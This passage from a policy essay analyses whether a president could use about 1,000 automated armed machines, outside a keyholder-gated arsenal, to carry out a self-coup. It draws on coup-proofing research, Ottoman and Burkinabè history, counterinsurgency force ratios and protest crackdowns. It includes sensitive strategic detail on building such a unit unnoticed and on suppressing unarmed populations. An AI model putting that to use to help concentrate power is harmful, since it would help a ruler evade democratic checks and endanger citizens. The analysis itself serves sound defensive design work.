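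These obstacles may be lower for a president who wants a single small unit. Many of them come from changing an enormous organisation, and a new guard force with hand-picked staff could avoid much of that. Steckler also describes a company with perhaps 15 employees that won a $30 million contract in mid-2025 and had its attack drone in combat less than a year later. A small supplier could provide a thousand machines, even if it could not equip an automated army.

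### When both sides have the same machines

If the gated arsenal contains machines of the same quality, e is one and automation gives the president no advantage in combat, so he needs one machine for every gated machine that arrives. The 20-to-one figure from Ukraine doesn't apply to this fight, because it compares drone crews with an army made up mostly of other soldiers.

Such advantages also tend to fade as opponents copy them. By Brovdi's count, Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May (*Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, Kyiv Independent, 2026). He thought they could reach 168,000 by the end of the year (Buderatskyi and Protz, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*, 2026).

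A gated arsenal would cancel the unit's advantage only if someone kept it up to date. A president who controls procurement could send the best software to the guard force first and let the 9,000 gated machines fall behind. With an e of four, the guard force's 1,000 machines would match 4,000 gated ones under the linear law or 2,000 under the square law. They still couldn't beat the full arsenal, but four times or twice as many gated machines would have to arrive in time to stop them. E would stay close to one if no armed unit could receive an upgrade before the gated force did. Inspectors could check compliance with that rule by comparing software versions, which is easier than judging a president's intentions.

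Modernising the arsenal would not shorten the wait for approvals, so *a* may be zero in the first few hours however good the machines are.

### Disabling an arsenal and controlling a country

Lanchester's laws describe the destruction of the other side's forces. A ruler who destroys those forces still has to govern, and heavy destruction doesn't guarantee political success. The United States used AI to help strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, but Steckler judges that the bombing has not brought strategic success. Russia launched more missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities within days of losing its bombers.

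Holding ground is harder than destroying equipment, though machines are starting to do some of it. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because the country is short of infantry. But keeping enemy soldiers out of a strip of land is much simpler than policing a city, where most people are unarmed and have a right to be there.

A president attempting a self-coup already holds office, so disabling the arsenal may be enough for him to win the military part of the contest. Even if the machines that need authorization destroyed all 1,000 of his, his opponents would still have to remove him from office.

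## How armies react when a ruler builds a second force

The president can use his 1,000 machines against the arsenal that needs authorization only if no one stops him before he finishes building them. Rulers have built private forces for centuries, usually to protect themselves from their own armies, and the armies have often objected. The officers' reactions give some idea of how long a new unit could grow before anyone tried to stop it.

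### Why rulers keep several forces

Counterbalancing means keeping armed forces outside the regular military's command so they can check the military. Presidential guards, militarized police, militias and armed intelligence services can all do this. Researchers usually count a force as a counterweight only if it has troops in or near the capital and answers to someone other than the generals.

There are two main explanations of how counterweights protect a ruler. Mehrl and Choulis (2021), in *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, say that counterweights needn't be loyal, because rival organisations find it hard to plot together. The other explanation is that members of a counterweight have a reason to fight for the existing government, because a new military government might disband or demote them.

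Mehrl and Choulis found that former French colonies rely more than other countries on counterbalancing the army with a second force, because France left behind paramilitary units that new governments could use for this purpose. Countries without such units had stronger armies, which deterred rulers from creating a rival and sometimes stopped them by force. Enlarging an existing guard is therefore probably easier than founding a new one.

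Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators are more likely to add rival forces after a failed coup, although the effect is moderate. An army that has just failed to remove a ruler may be unable to object.

### What counterweights do to coups

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) tested whether counterbalancing works, using statistics on security forces in many countries and case studies of 16 coup attempts, of which 12 failed and four succeeded. The full dataset, published later in *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021), covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010.

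De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. In the case studies, this was mainly because some soldiers had reasons to resist the coup. Plotters' difficulty coordinating across different forces mattered much less. Army strength doesn't seem to explain the result, since it correlates only weakly with both counterbalancing and coup success.

Rulers who counterbalance the army with a second force don't face fewer coup attempts, and an attempt is more likely in the year after a new force is created. De Bruin attributes this to officers resenting the new force and fearing that they will lose money and influence to it. But rulers may also create new forces because they already expect a coup. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule this out, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book.

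The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarized police show no statistically significant link with it. This doesn't prove that guards are safe. Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard in the 1960s, and the army overthrew him in 1966. Most palace guards are also small compared with the army, whereas 1,000 machines that need nobody's approval could be the strongest force in the capital on the day they arrive.

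Counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, because they can fight back. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to a civil war. Most coup attempts don't escalate to civil war, with or without a counterweight.

Gutmann, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has done his own research and doubts that counterbalancing prevents coups. His doubt fits De Bruin's finding about the number of attempts. He would have liked to see whether her result on coup success holds with other measures of counterbalancing.

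### Guards and the capture of leaders

Presidential guards have a more specific job than other counterweights, which is to keep plotters away from the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 to see how well they do it. With other factors held constant, plotters who captured the leader succeeded about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% for those who didn't. Plotters captured the leader in about 56% of attempts without a presidential guard and 28% of attempts with one.

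These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a guard helps. If it affects the outcome only by preventing capture, the chance that a coup succeeds is

0.56 × 84% + 0.44 × 25% ≈ 58% without a guard, and

0.28 × 84% + 0.72 × 25% ≈ 42% with one.

The true difference could be smaller, because plotters who are already winning for other reasons also find it easier to capture the leader. Matthews also left out attempts in which the guard joined the plot, so the estimate applies only to guards that stay loyal.

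Two of Matthews's cases show why a guard's location can matter more than its size. In November 1960, rebels surrounded the palace of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, and seized the army headquarters and broadcasting stations. Diem's guard held the palace until two loyal divisions arrived from outside the capital. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of about 30,000 but no presidential guard. In August 1975, two army battalions attacked at dawn. One group killed him at his home while others surrounded the militia's bases.

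Most of these forces protected a sitting ruler, as the president's machines would. If officers tried to remove him after he had closed the legislature, they would in effect be attempting a coup against a leader with a strong guard, and the evidence on counterweights suggests that a guard like this makes a coup less likely to succeed. Like Diem's guard, his machines might only have to hold out until undecided commanders took his side.

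The same evidence is little help in understanding self-coups. De Bruin says in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that her book is about traditional military coups, in countries with weaker norms against such coups than the United States has. Matthews removed the few self-coups from his data.

Machines would also change both mechanisms. They would resist a coup because their commander ordered them to, not to protect their careers, and plotters couldn't win them over by promising good posts under the next government. But like Wagner, the unit would depend on one person. If officers captured the president, his machines might stop fighting, or the officers might force him to order them to stand down. Some of the machines would therefore have to stay around him at all times.

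Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that coup-proofing is more likely to contribute to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because leaders then hesitate to send their best units away to fight. A president who feared his own army would have the same problem if protests spread to other cities.

### The Ottoman army that stayed in its barracks

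The Ottoman sultan Selim III built a second force because the Janissaries, the empire's old infantry corps, kept losing wars. The Janissaries had great influence in Istanbul and a history of deposing sultans. *The Nizam-I Cedid Army under Sultan Selim III 1789-1807* (Shaw, 1965) describes how the sultan and his grand vizier, or chief minister, secretly started a European-style corps in 1792 with about 100 recruits. They put its training ground ten miles outside the city to avoid provoking opposition before the corps could meet it with force.

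When the sultan's council discussed the plan that spring, its members disagreed about how to avoid provoking the Janissaries. The grand vizier, Yusuf Pasha, warned that the Janissaries would revolt against a separate army before it was strong enough to defend itself. He wanted to make the new army part of the old system, at least formally. His opponents answered that the old corps would constantly obstruct it and would protest if any of their own revenue paid for it. As a compromise, the council gave the new army its own treasury but made it, on paper, a branch of the palace guards known as the Gardeners.

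This worked for a long time. The army had only 468 men and 20 officers when Selim announced it in 1794. By July 1801 it had more than 9,000 men, and by the end of 1806 it had 22,685, about half of them in Anatolia. Shaw also gives almost 10,000 for the end of the reign, so the total is uncertain. But many recruits deserted with their new weapons and became robbers, and others plundered villages near the capital, which ruined the government's efforts to make the army popular.

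In 1806 Selim tried to extend the new army into the Balkans. The Janissaries there joined local magnates to resist, and his troops withdrew. The following May, auxiliary soldiers in the forts along the Bosphorus rebelled and marched on Istanbul. Artillerymen, Janissaries and civilians joined them on the way, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *Istanbul during the Events of 1807 and 1808*. Selim left his new army in its barracks and abolished it to appease the rebels, who deposed him anyway. The revolt lasted five days and killed 15 people, most of them senior officials, but the new army's barracks were not damaged.

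Fighting might not have saved Selim's new army, since the next attempt did involve fighting and also failed. Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a provincial strongman who became grand vizier in July 1808, revived the army under another name. When the Janissaries rebelled that November, its soldiers fought them in the streets and two warships shelled the areas where the rebels had gathered. Some shells hit mosques, which angered the public, and Alemdar's harsh rule had already made him unpopular. He died in the revolt, and the sultan had to disband the force.

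### What changed by 1826

That sultan was Mahmud II, who kept his throne partly because he was the last surviving male of the dynasty. *Chasing Janissary Ghosts* (Sunar, 2022) describes the years of harassment and humiliation he then endured from the Janissaries. He waited almost 18 years before challenging them again.

In the meantime, Mahmud put loyal officers in charge of the artillery and won over leading religious scholars. In May 1826 he announced a new corps that would recruit from the Janissaries themselves, and he got their senior officers to agree to it in writing. When the Janissaries rebelled in June, he could accuse them of breaking their promise. The artillery, which had joined the rebels in 1807, fired on the Janissary barracks, and many residents of the city sided with the sultan. The fighting ended within a day, and two days later Mahmud abolished the Janissary corps.

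Mahmud beat the Janissaries with older units whose commanders he had spent years choosing, and by then the Janissaries had lost much of their public support. The size of the new force can't explain why he succeeded and Selim failed. Selim had thousands of trained soldiers outside Janissary control, while Mahmud's new corps had been drilling for only a few days when the revolt began. The army that replaced the Janissaries didn't exist until after he had beaten them.

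A president who followed Mahmud's example would put less effort into buying machines and more into appointing the people who could oppose them. In the invented scenario, those people are the keyholders and the commanders of the army's human soldiers. A designer who watches only the size of the unchecked unit could therefore miss these appointments, which matter more.

### Burkina Faso, 2015

President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso created an elite guard, the Presidential Security Regiment, which had about 1,300 soldiers in a military of roughly 11,000. It had better equipment and pay than the rest of the army and was based beside the presidential palace. The guard remained in place after mass protests drove Compaoré out in October 2014.

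On 14 September 2015, a commission recommended that the transitional government disband the regiment. Two days later, the regiment's soldiers burst into a cabinet meeting and took the interim president and prime minister hostage. General Gilbert Diendéré, long Compaoré's closest military aide, declared himself head of state. His soldiers fired on protesters in the capital, and more than ten people died over the following days.

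For several days the army's commanders did little. Then, on 21 September, units from garrisons elsewhere in the country marched on the capital, and crowds cheered them. The two sides agreed to avoid a battle, and the interim president returned to office on 23 September. The government dissolved the regiment two days later. Some of its soldiers refused to disarm, so the army shelled their camp on 29 September and took it.

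The guard made up about 12% of the military, a larger share than any of the small forces in the earlier table, and it was strong enough to capture the government in minutes. But it couldn't hold out against the rest of the army once other garrisons decided to move against it. In Niger in 2023, commanders decided not to move. In Burkina Faso, public protest probably made it easier for officers to believe that their colleagues would march too.

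The guard seized power when it was about to lose its position. De Bruin attributes the same motive to regular officers who attempt coups against rulers who have created new counterweights. A force built to prevent coups can therefore provoke one, whether the government expands it or abolishes it. Some guards end up governing. A July 2026 article listed on Journal of Democracy's *Civil-military relations* page argues that war has turned Iran's Revolutionary Guard from the regime's main tool of coercion into the regime itself.

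An automated unit would not rebel to avoid being disbanded, but it would remain after the president left office, under the control of whoever held the command codes. A successor who wanted to dismantle it would first have to get those codes, possibly from people who expected to go to prison once they handed them over.

### Surviving long enough to be useful

The smallest force that could seize power may be much smaller than the smallest one that could survive if opponents noticed it early and attacked. Yusuf Pasha's warning in 1792 rested on this distinction, which also applies to automated forces. A few hundred machines might be enough to close an unsuspecting parliament but still be an easy target while in a warehouse.

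Suppose outsiders notice the unit when it has d machines, it can defend itself once it has s machines, and it grows by g machines a month. It is then exposed for (s − d) / g months. If opponents have a chance h of stopping it in each of those months, the chance that it survives is

(1 − h)^((s − d) / g).

Suppose outsiders notice the president's unit at 100 machines, and it needs 1,000 to defend itself, which by the earlier parity calculation is enough if no more than 11% of the gated machines arrive. If the factory delivers 50 a month, the unit is exposed for 18 months. With a 5% chance each month that someone stops it, it survives 40% of the time. If the factory delivers 500 a month, the unit is exposed for less than two months and survives 91% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

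Speed of production is therefore one of the main differences between an automated unit and Selim's army, which took 14 years to recruit and train. Secrecy also helps the ruler because it raises d, and so does a harmless label. Selim hid his soldiers among the palace gardeners, and a president could describe 1,000 machines as an upgrade to the existing guard. So it would be safer to count the armed machines under each commander than to watch for new organisations.

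A president who fears being stopped also has a reason to act early. If 300 machines could close parliament and the factory delivers 50 a month, he could act after only four months of exposure, with an 81% chance of getting that far. He would then have to survive the reaction with 300 machines instead of 1,000. A rule that makes a build-up slower and more visible reduces the force a president is likely to have, but it may lead him to act sooner.

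The formula treats s as fixed, but Selim's experience suggests that s can rise as the unit grows. At first the new army worried mainly the Janissaries. Once it expanded into the provinces and took over land and tax revenue there, it threatened many more people, and some of them joined the opposition. A unit that stayed small and in the capital might never provoke such a large coalition.

### Whether keyholders would react like officers

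Keyholders are among the people who could stop the president's unit, but they don't stand to lose all the same things as threatened officers. The Janissaries' place in Ottoman society rested on their monopoly of military weapons and skills, so a new army threatened their pay, their status and ultimately their lives. Keyholders would similarly lose power, since their approval would matter much less once the president had machines that didn't need it. But judges and legislators have courts to run and elections to win, and they don't lose salary or promotion because the president buys a guard force, so they might not see the purchase as urgent until the machines were sent to the buildings where they work.

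Keyholders also have no troops of their own. An angry colonel can order a battalion to move, as several did in Burkina Faso, but a judge who holds a key needs four other people to approve before any gated machine leaves its depot. Even with that approval, the keyholders would be attacking a unit that the president had bought legally and hadn't yet misused. Few judges would agree to that, and the public could reasonably call it a coup.

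When a ruler creates a new force, officers may respond by trying to overthrow an elected government. Keyholders are very unlikely to do so, which makes them safer than officers in one respect. But a ruler who fears an army's reaction has a reason not to build a private force. If automation leaves the country with few human officers and gives their role to seven civilians and officials, much of that deterrent disappears.

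The human officers who remain might not make up for this. They would have the usual reasons to resent a privileged guard, and a machine that does a soldier's job may seem more threatening than a better-paid soldier. But the gated arsenal has already taken over much of the army's work, so they may be used to machines replacing soldiers. They would also know that they could not use most of the country's firepower unless the keyholders released it.

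Keyholders would probably object through hearings, lawsuits and budget votes, which take months. That might be fast enough if a factory delivers 50 machines a month, but not if it delivers 500. A designer could give them more time by requiring the government to notify all seven keyholders of every order for armed machines, and by letting any three of them pause deliveries for, say, 90 days. Like the off-switch, a pause would be easier to approve than an attack. However, it would need a wartime exception, which a president could try to invoke by exaggerating a foreign threat.

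## How much force it takes to hold down an unarmed population

Even if the president's unit survives its build-up and no gated machines arrive to fight it, he still has to govern people who may refuse to obey him. Military planners usually estimate how large a force this takes by using force density, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Their figures come from wars against armed rebels.

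### The rule of 20 per 1,000

The best-known figure is 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, James Quinlivan (1995) of the research organisation RAND examined only 13 past operations and found that Britain had used about that many in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The US Army and Marine Corps still adopted the figure as a minimum in a 2006 field manual, although McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, showed that some of the assumptions behind it were questionable.

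Later studies produced very different numbers. The table applies them to a country of 10 million people.

| Estimate | Per 1,000 people | Force for 10 million | People that 1,000 soldiers could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army study's minimum | 2.8 | 28,000 | 357,000 |
| 50% chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 16 | 160,000 | 62,500 |
| Quinlivan's rule | 20 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| 75% chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 40 | 400,000 | 25,000 |

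The lowest figure comes from Steven Goode of the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, who studied 42 conflicts. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, Goode concluded that a government needs at least 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, and more as violence increases. That minimum is smaller, relative to population, than an ordinary big-city police force. New York City, for example, has about four police officers per 1,000 residents.

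Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, studied 41 conflicts for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. They estimated a 50% chance of success at 16 per 1,000 people and a 75% chance at 40. Governments lost 10 of the 14 conflicts with fewer than 15 per 1,000 and succeeded in 15 of the 18 with 40 or more. But they counted a conflict as a success whenever the government avoided military defeat, even if the result was indecisive. They also counted only the people living where the fighting took place, and most studies that used the whole country's population found no clear link between density and outcome.

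The estimates describe armies of a normal size and can't be extended to very small forces, such as a unit of 1,000. The fitted curve is a standard logistic one, so each equal step in density multiplies the odds of avoiding defeat by the same amount. Going from 16 to 40 per 1,000 raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. Going from 16 to zero should therefore divide them by 3^(16/24), or about 2.1, which would still give a government with no soldiers at all a 32% chance of avoiding defeat.

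Jeffrey Friedman tested the idea on the largest sample, 171 campaigns since the First World War. Higher density in the area of operations helped, but he found no support for a threshold of 20 per 1,000 or any other number. In his model, raising the density from 5 to 80 per 1,000 increased the chance of success by less than 15%. Studies disagree partly because researchers classify the winners differently. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* mentions a check of 36 conflicts that appear in five datasets, where all five listed the same result for only 11 of them.

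In a country of 10 million, the president's 1,000 machines would amount to 0.1 per 1,000 people. Each machine would have to do the work of 28 soldiers to reach Goode's minimum, or of 200 to reach Quinlivan's figure.

### Why the figures fit unarmed people poorly

Soldiers fighting an insurgency spend much of their time protecting themselves and guarding bridges, convoys and officials against attack. Because unarmed people don't ambush patrols, a single machine might be able to hold a street corner that would have required a platoon in Malaya. The force needed per resident could therefore be far smaller.

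However, many more people can join a protest than an insurgency. The Dupuy Institute found that governments facing broadly popular insurgencies won about three quarters of the time when they outnumbered the rebels by at least ten to one. If 350,000 people in the invented country joined a protest movement, the same ratio would require 3.5 million soldiers and police, more than a third of the population. Plenty of governments have survived large protests with a tiny fraction of that, so the ratio doesn't apply to unarmed movements. Success also has to be measured differently, because protesters can't defeat an army militarily. They win when the government gives way or others stop obeying it.

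The force required also depends on the strategy. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that a government needs a higher force density when it tries to protect and coerce the whole population than when it concentrates on the enemy's fighters. A ruler who only wants to keep people out of the main squares needs a smaller force than one who wants to control what they do at work and at home.

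These densities usually include local forces. Kneece and colleagues, for example, counted American, allied and Iraqi troops together to get a density of 20 per 1,000 for the 2007 surge in Iraq. The size of the unit the president needs therefore depends heavily on what the ordinary police do after the self-coup. A country of 10 million might have 30,000 police officers, which is already above Goode's minimum. If they keep working, he needs his own machines only for the orders they refuse, but if they all stay at home, he is 27,000 short of even the lowest estimate.

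### Amritsar, Beijing and Iran

Cases in which security forces killed large numbers of mostly unarmed people are a better guide, but there are few of them and the death tolls are uncertain.

| Case | Forces used | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amritsar, April 1919 | 90 soldiers, of whom 50 fired | 379 by the official count; about 1,000 by the Indian National Congress's | The crowd fled; a national campaign against British rule began the next year |
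| Beijing, June 1989 | Around 200,000 soldiers by common estimates | 200–300 according to the government; several hundred to several thousand by other estimates | The protests ended and the government survived |
| Iran, January 2026 | Revolutionary Guards, militia, police and plain-clothes agents; no reliable total | 3,117 according to the government; over 7,000 by a rights group's count; 12,000–20,000 by other estimates | Street protests almost stopped within a week |

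In Amritsar, soldiers under Brigadier General Reginald Dyer massacred people in a crowd of many thousands that had gathered in a walled public garden, some to protest and others during a festival. Dyer later told an inquiry that he had wanted to affect opinion throughout the Punjab, not merely to clear the garden. The province did become quieter, under martial law. But the massacre turned many moderate Indians against British rule, and Mohandas Gandhi launched his first nationwide campaign of non-cooperation in 1920.

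Fifty soldiers were enough to clear the garden in Amritsar, but they couldn't have governed the city, let alone the Punjab. Before the First World War, Britain ruled more than 300 million people in India with an army of roughly 230,000, most of them Indians. An army this small, with less than one soldier per 1,000 people, was enough because Indians also staffed the police, the courts, the railways and the tax offices. Gandhi campaigned for them to stop doing this work.

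The Chinese government needed far more soldiers in 1989. When it declared martial law in May, crowds blocked the army's columns on the roads into Beijing, and the troops pulled back. They returned on the night of 3 June with orders to reach Tiananmen Square, and fired on people in their way. Beijing had about 10 million people, so the 200,000 soldiers came to about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. This matches Quinlivan's figure only by coincidence, but the size of the force shows how many soldiers the leadership thought it needed for one city.

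One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing. The army replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and his soldiers went in under other commanders. His refusal made little difference because the leadership had many other units to send. A president with 1,000 machines and a reluctant army would have no such reserve.

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 over the collapsing currency and spread to all 31 provinces. At first the security forces mainly tried to disperse people. A teacher who was in central Tehran told DW that the rows of soldiers there were "totally outnumbered". The authorities cut off the internet and telephone lines on 8 January. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered the forces to act "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding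 Mission* (2026). Most of the killing happened on those two days. Amnesty International (2026) calls January 2026 the deadliest period of repression in its decades of research on Iran.

The UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran (2026)* includes daily counts by two American research groups. They recorded 116 protests in the day after the peak began, 60 the following day, 22 on 11 January, seven on 13 January, and one in total from 14 to 28 January. The blackout hid many protests, so these counts are too low, but witnesses also described streets that had gone quiet.

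Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many people carried out the crackdown. Before the war with the United States and Israel that began in February, the Revolutionary Guards had about 190,000 members, or about two for every 1,000 Iranians. Even with the police and the part-time Basij militia, the total was probably well below the 1.8 million that Quinlivan's rule would require. Iran's government therefore ended protests across a very large country with fewer personnel per resident than most of the counterinsurgency figures suggest are needed. It still used hundreds of times as many people as the president's unit has machines.

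In both Beijing and Iran, outnumbered forces failed to control the streets until they were willing to kill large numbers of people. That willingness partly made up for their lack of numbers, and it is the quality obedient machines would supply most reliably. A ruler who didn't have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire might need a far smaller force to clear a square than governments have needed in the past.

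### One crowd and two hundred towns

A unit that can clear any one public square may still be too small to control a country. The Home Office bulletin cites a count of 656 protests in 201 Iranian cities during the first month. If the president had to send machines to 201 cities at once, he would have about five for each.

The machines can move between protests, so the timing of protests matters as much as their number. Suppose it takes 50 machines (an invented figure) to disperse a typical crowd. The unit could deal with 20 crowds on the same evening, or with several hundred over a month if they came one after another. Protesters do best when many towns protest at once, but they face the same coordination problem as the garrison commanders, and a communications blackout makes it worse. The UN mission notes that during Iran's blackout, people didn't know what was happening elsewhere in the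 country.

Fear can also spread from one city to places where the unit has never been. Many other Chinese cities had protests in 1989, and most of these ended after the killings in Beijing without the army having to repeat the killings elsewhere. Dyer hoped for a similar effect. A president facing 200 towns might therefore need only enough machines for 20 at once, if people in the other 180 believe they could be next.

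The belief has to last, though, and maintaining it takes people. Amnesty International reports that after the Iranian killings, the authorities imposed night curfews, sent out armed patrols and banned gatherings. A resident near Tehran described checkpoints on every block. In RFE/RL's *Iranians Living Under Virtual Lockdown After Deadly Protests*, a man who left the country in mid-January said armed men were stopping cars at random and making people unlock their phones. Ten checkpoints with five machines each need 50 machines at any moment. If each machine spends two thirds of its time charging, under repair or on the move, they need 150. At that rate, the president's whole unit could staff 67 checkpoints, while a large city has thousands of street corners.

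Nine months after the January massacre, Iranians tempted to protest were still too afraid to, according to Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad ushers in* (2026). By then the government had also survived months of air attacks and the death of its supreme leader. The war makes it hard to tell how much of the lack of protest was due to the massacre, since bombing can rally people behind a government. It also gives the authorities an excuse to treat protesters as spies.

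### What research on protest movements has found

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns. More people can take part in a boycott or a march than in guerrilla warfare, and a large movement has more relatives, neighbours and former classmates among the soldiers and officials whose cooperation the government needs.

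In a 2008 article, they estimated that a nonviolent campaign was 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defected. This figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds. If a campaign without defections has a one-in-three chance, its odds are 1 to 2, and multiplying them by 46 gives 23 to 1, or a 96% chance. The estimate probably exaggerates defection's effect, because soldiers are also more likely to change sides when a government is already losing, as Singh's officers did. But even if the effect were much smaller, protesters facing machines that would not defect would lose a serious advantage.

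Iran's leaders seem to have chosen their enforcers with defection in mind. On 10 January, the analyst H.A. Hellyer told CNN, in an interview listed as RUSI's *Iran’s troubled regime cracks down hard as Trump ratchets up pressure* (2026), that there had been no serious defections from the elite or the security forces. The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* later cited an Israeli television report that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had defected. According to the television report, which relied on unnamed intelligence sources from countries hostile to Iran, the supreme leader had put the Revolutionary Guards in charge partly because he feared that the police and the regular army would defect. Long War Journal (2026), published by a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reported that the government had also brought in more than 800 fighters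 from Lebanon and Iraq. If so, they added little to the size of the Iranian forces, but they would have had fewer relatives among the protesters.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful, even against human enforcers. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 65% in the 1990s. Average peak participation also fell, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth thinks movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, while governments had learned to divide and discredit them.

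A more hopeful number, familiar to many activists, comes from Chenoweth, who found that no government in the original data had withstood a campaign that drew 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the invented country that would be 350,000 people. Chenoweth has since warned against treating the figure as a law. Very few campaigns have been that large, most successful ones were smaller, and many people may join because a government is already collapsing. At least two campaigns, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, passed 3.5% and failed. Iran may be a third. The UN mission refers to millions of people in the streets, and 3.5% of Iranians is a little over three million, but nobody has a dependable count.

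In every campaign in these data, the enforcers could defect, which gave protesters one of their main ways of winning. We can't tell from these figures how often protesters would win if enforcers couldn't defect.

### When the enforcers can't defect

Protesters can win even if no soldier changes sides. In March 1920 a naval brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The regular army's leaders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. It called for a general strike, and around 12 million workers joined, which cut off the capital's trams, water and electricity. Kapp's side reportedly struggled to find anyone to type its manifesto. Officials in the ministries ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

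The 5,000 soldiers who took Berlin for Kapp obeyed him, and no other force attacked them. Machines in their place would also have had no way to run the trams or persuade the bank. This makes the Kapp putsch the most encouraging precedent for a population facing an unchecked unit.

South Africa's white-led security forces also stayed largely loyal during the 1980s, but the government weakened anyway as strikes and boycotts spread, foreign banks stopped renewing loans, and other countries imposed sanctions. The end of the Cold War helped bring the government to negotiate in 1990, and it held a free election in 1994. Unlike the Berlin strike, this took many years, and thousands of people died.

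Bahrain is the closest thing to a test of whether enforcers stay loyal when they have little in common with the crowd. In February and March 2011, a large part of its small population protested against the monarchy. Most of the protesters came from the Shia majority, while the government had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni families and from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 more police and soldiers. Few of the enforcers defected, and the protests collapsed.

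A general strike called by Bahraini unions also failed. Foreigners made up most of the workforce and could be deported if they joined, and much of the government's revenue came from oil, which takes few people to produce. Employers dismissed thousands of strikers. The government could do without the protesters' loyalty and much of their labour, which is roughly the position of a ruler with automated enforcers and an automated economy.

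Wider automation would weaken the four remaining sources of pressure to different degrees.

Officials' refusal to work will probably be the first kind of refusal to lose its effect. Software can already do much office work, and an AI system could have typed Kapp's manifesto. A president could use such systems to issue permits, pay salaries and send tax demands while civil servants stayed at home. Some refusals would still hinder him, especially by people whose signature or access code the law or another institution requires, such as judges and central bankers.

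Strikes should stay effective for longer, at least where the work is physical. Robots do a much smaller share of a city's repair, transport and maintenance than software does of its paperwork. When oil workers went on strike in Iran in late 1978, oil exports almost stopped, and the shah fell a few months later. A government with automated wells and ports would not have that problem, although it would still depend on whoever maintained them. The number of people who can stop an industry therefore matters, just as the number of operators per machine does inside the unit. Fifty technicians have more power each than 50,000 workers, but a ruler can bribe, threaten or guard 50 people much more easily.

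How much revenue a state loses to strikes depends partly on how it raises money. Rich democracies get about half of their tax revenue from wages and social insurance contributions. If machines did most of the work, the state would have to tax the companies that owned them instead, and a strike or tax boycott by ordinary people would cost it little. The owners of those companies might gain the leverage that workers had lost. A ruler would have to keep the owners on his side, but they would have no particular reason to use their influence to help protesters.

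Foreign pressure is the exception, because automation could strengthen it. Few countries can make the advanced chips that AI systems run on, and a unit that relies on imported chips, batteries and software updates gives foreign suppliers leverage over the ruler. However, sanctions are slow, and allies may decide they need him. Bahrain's neighbours sent help to its government.

### Haiti's drones and the control of territory

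A ruler without enough ground machines might try to control people from the air. In March 2025 Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up a task force that attacks gangs with small explosive drones. It works under his office, outside the usual police command, and includes foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company founded by the American Erik Prince. The task force is a modest example of a force that one politician controls, although people still fly the drones.

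Human rights researchers counted more than 1,200 deaths from the strikes, in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the dead were reportedly gang members, but at least 17 were children, several of whom died in a single strike on the Cité Soleil district in September 2025.

By UN estimates, the gangs expanded their control of Port-au-Prince from about 85% at the start of 2025 to about 90% by the middle of the year, and they also spread into the countryside north of the capital. The strikes forced some leaders into hiding and may have saved the last districts the government held, as its supporters argue. But an exploding drone can't search a house, reopen a school or stop gunmen from coming back the next day. The government regained streets only by sending in police officers who stayed, and it had few to send because Haiti has only about one officer per 1,000 people. In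 September 2025 the UN Security Council approved a larger international force of up to 5,500 people.

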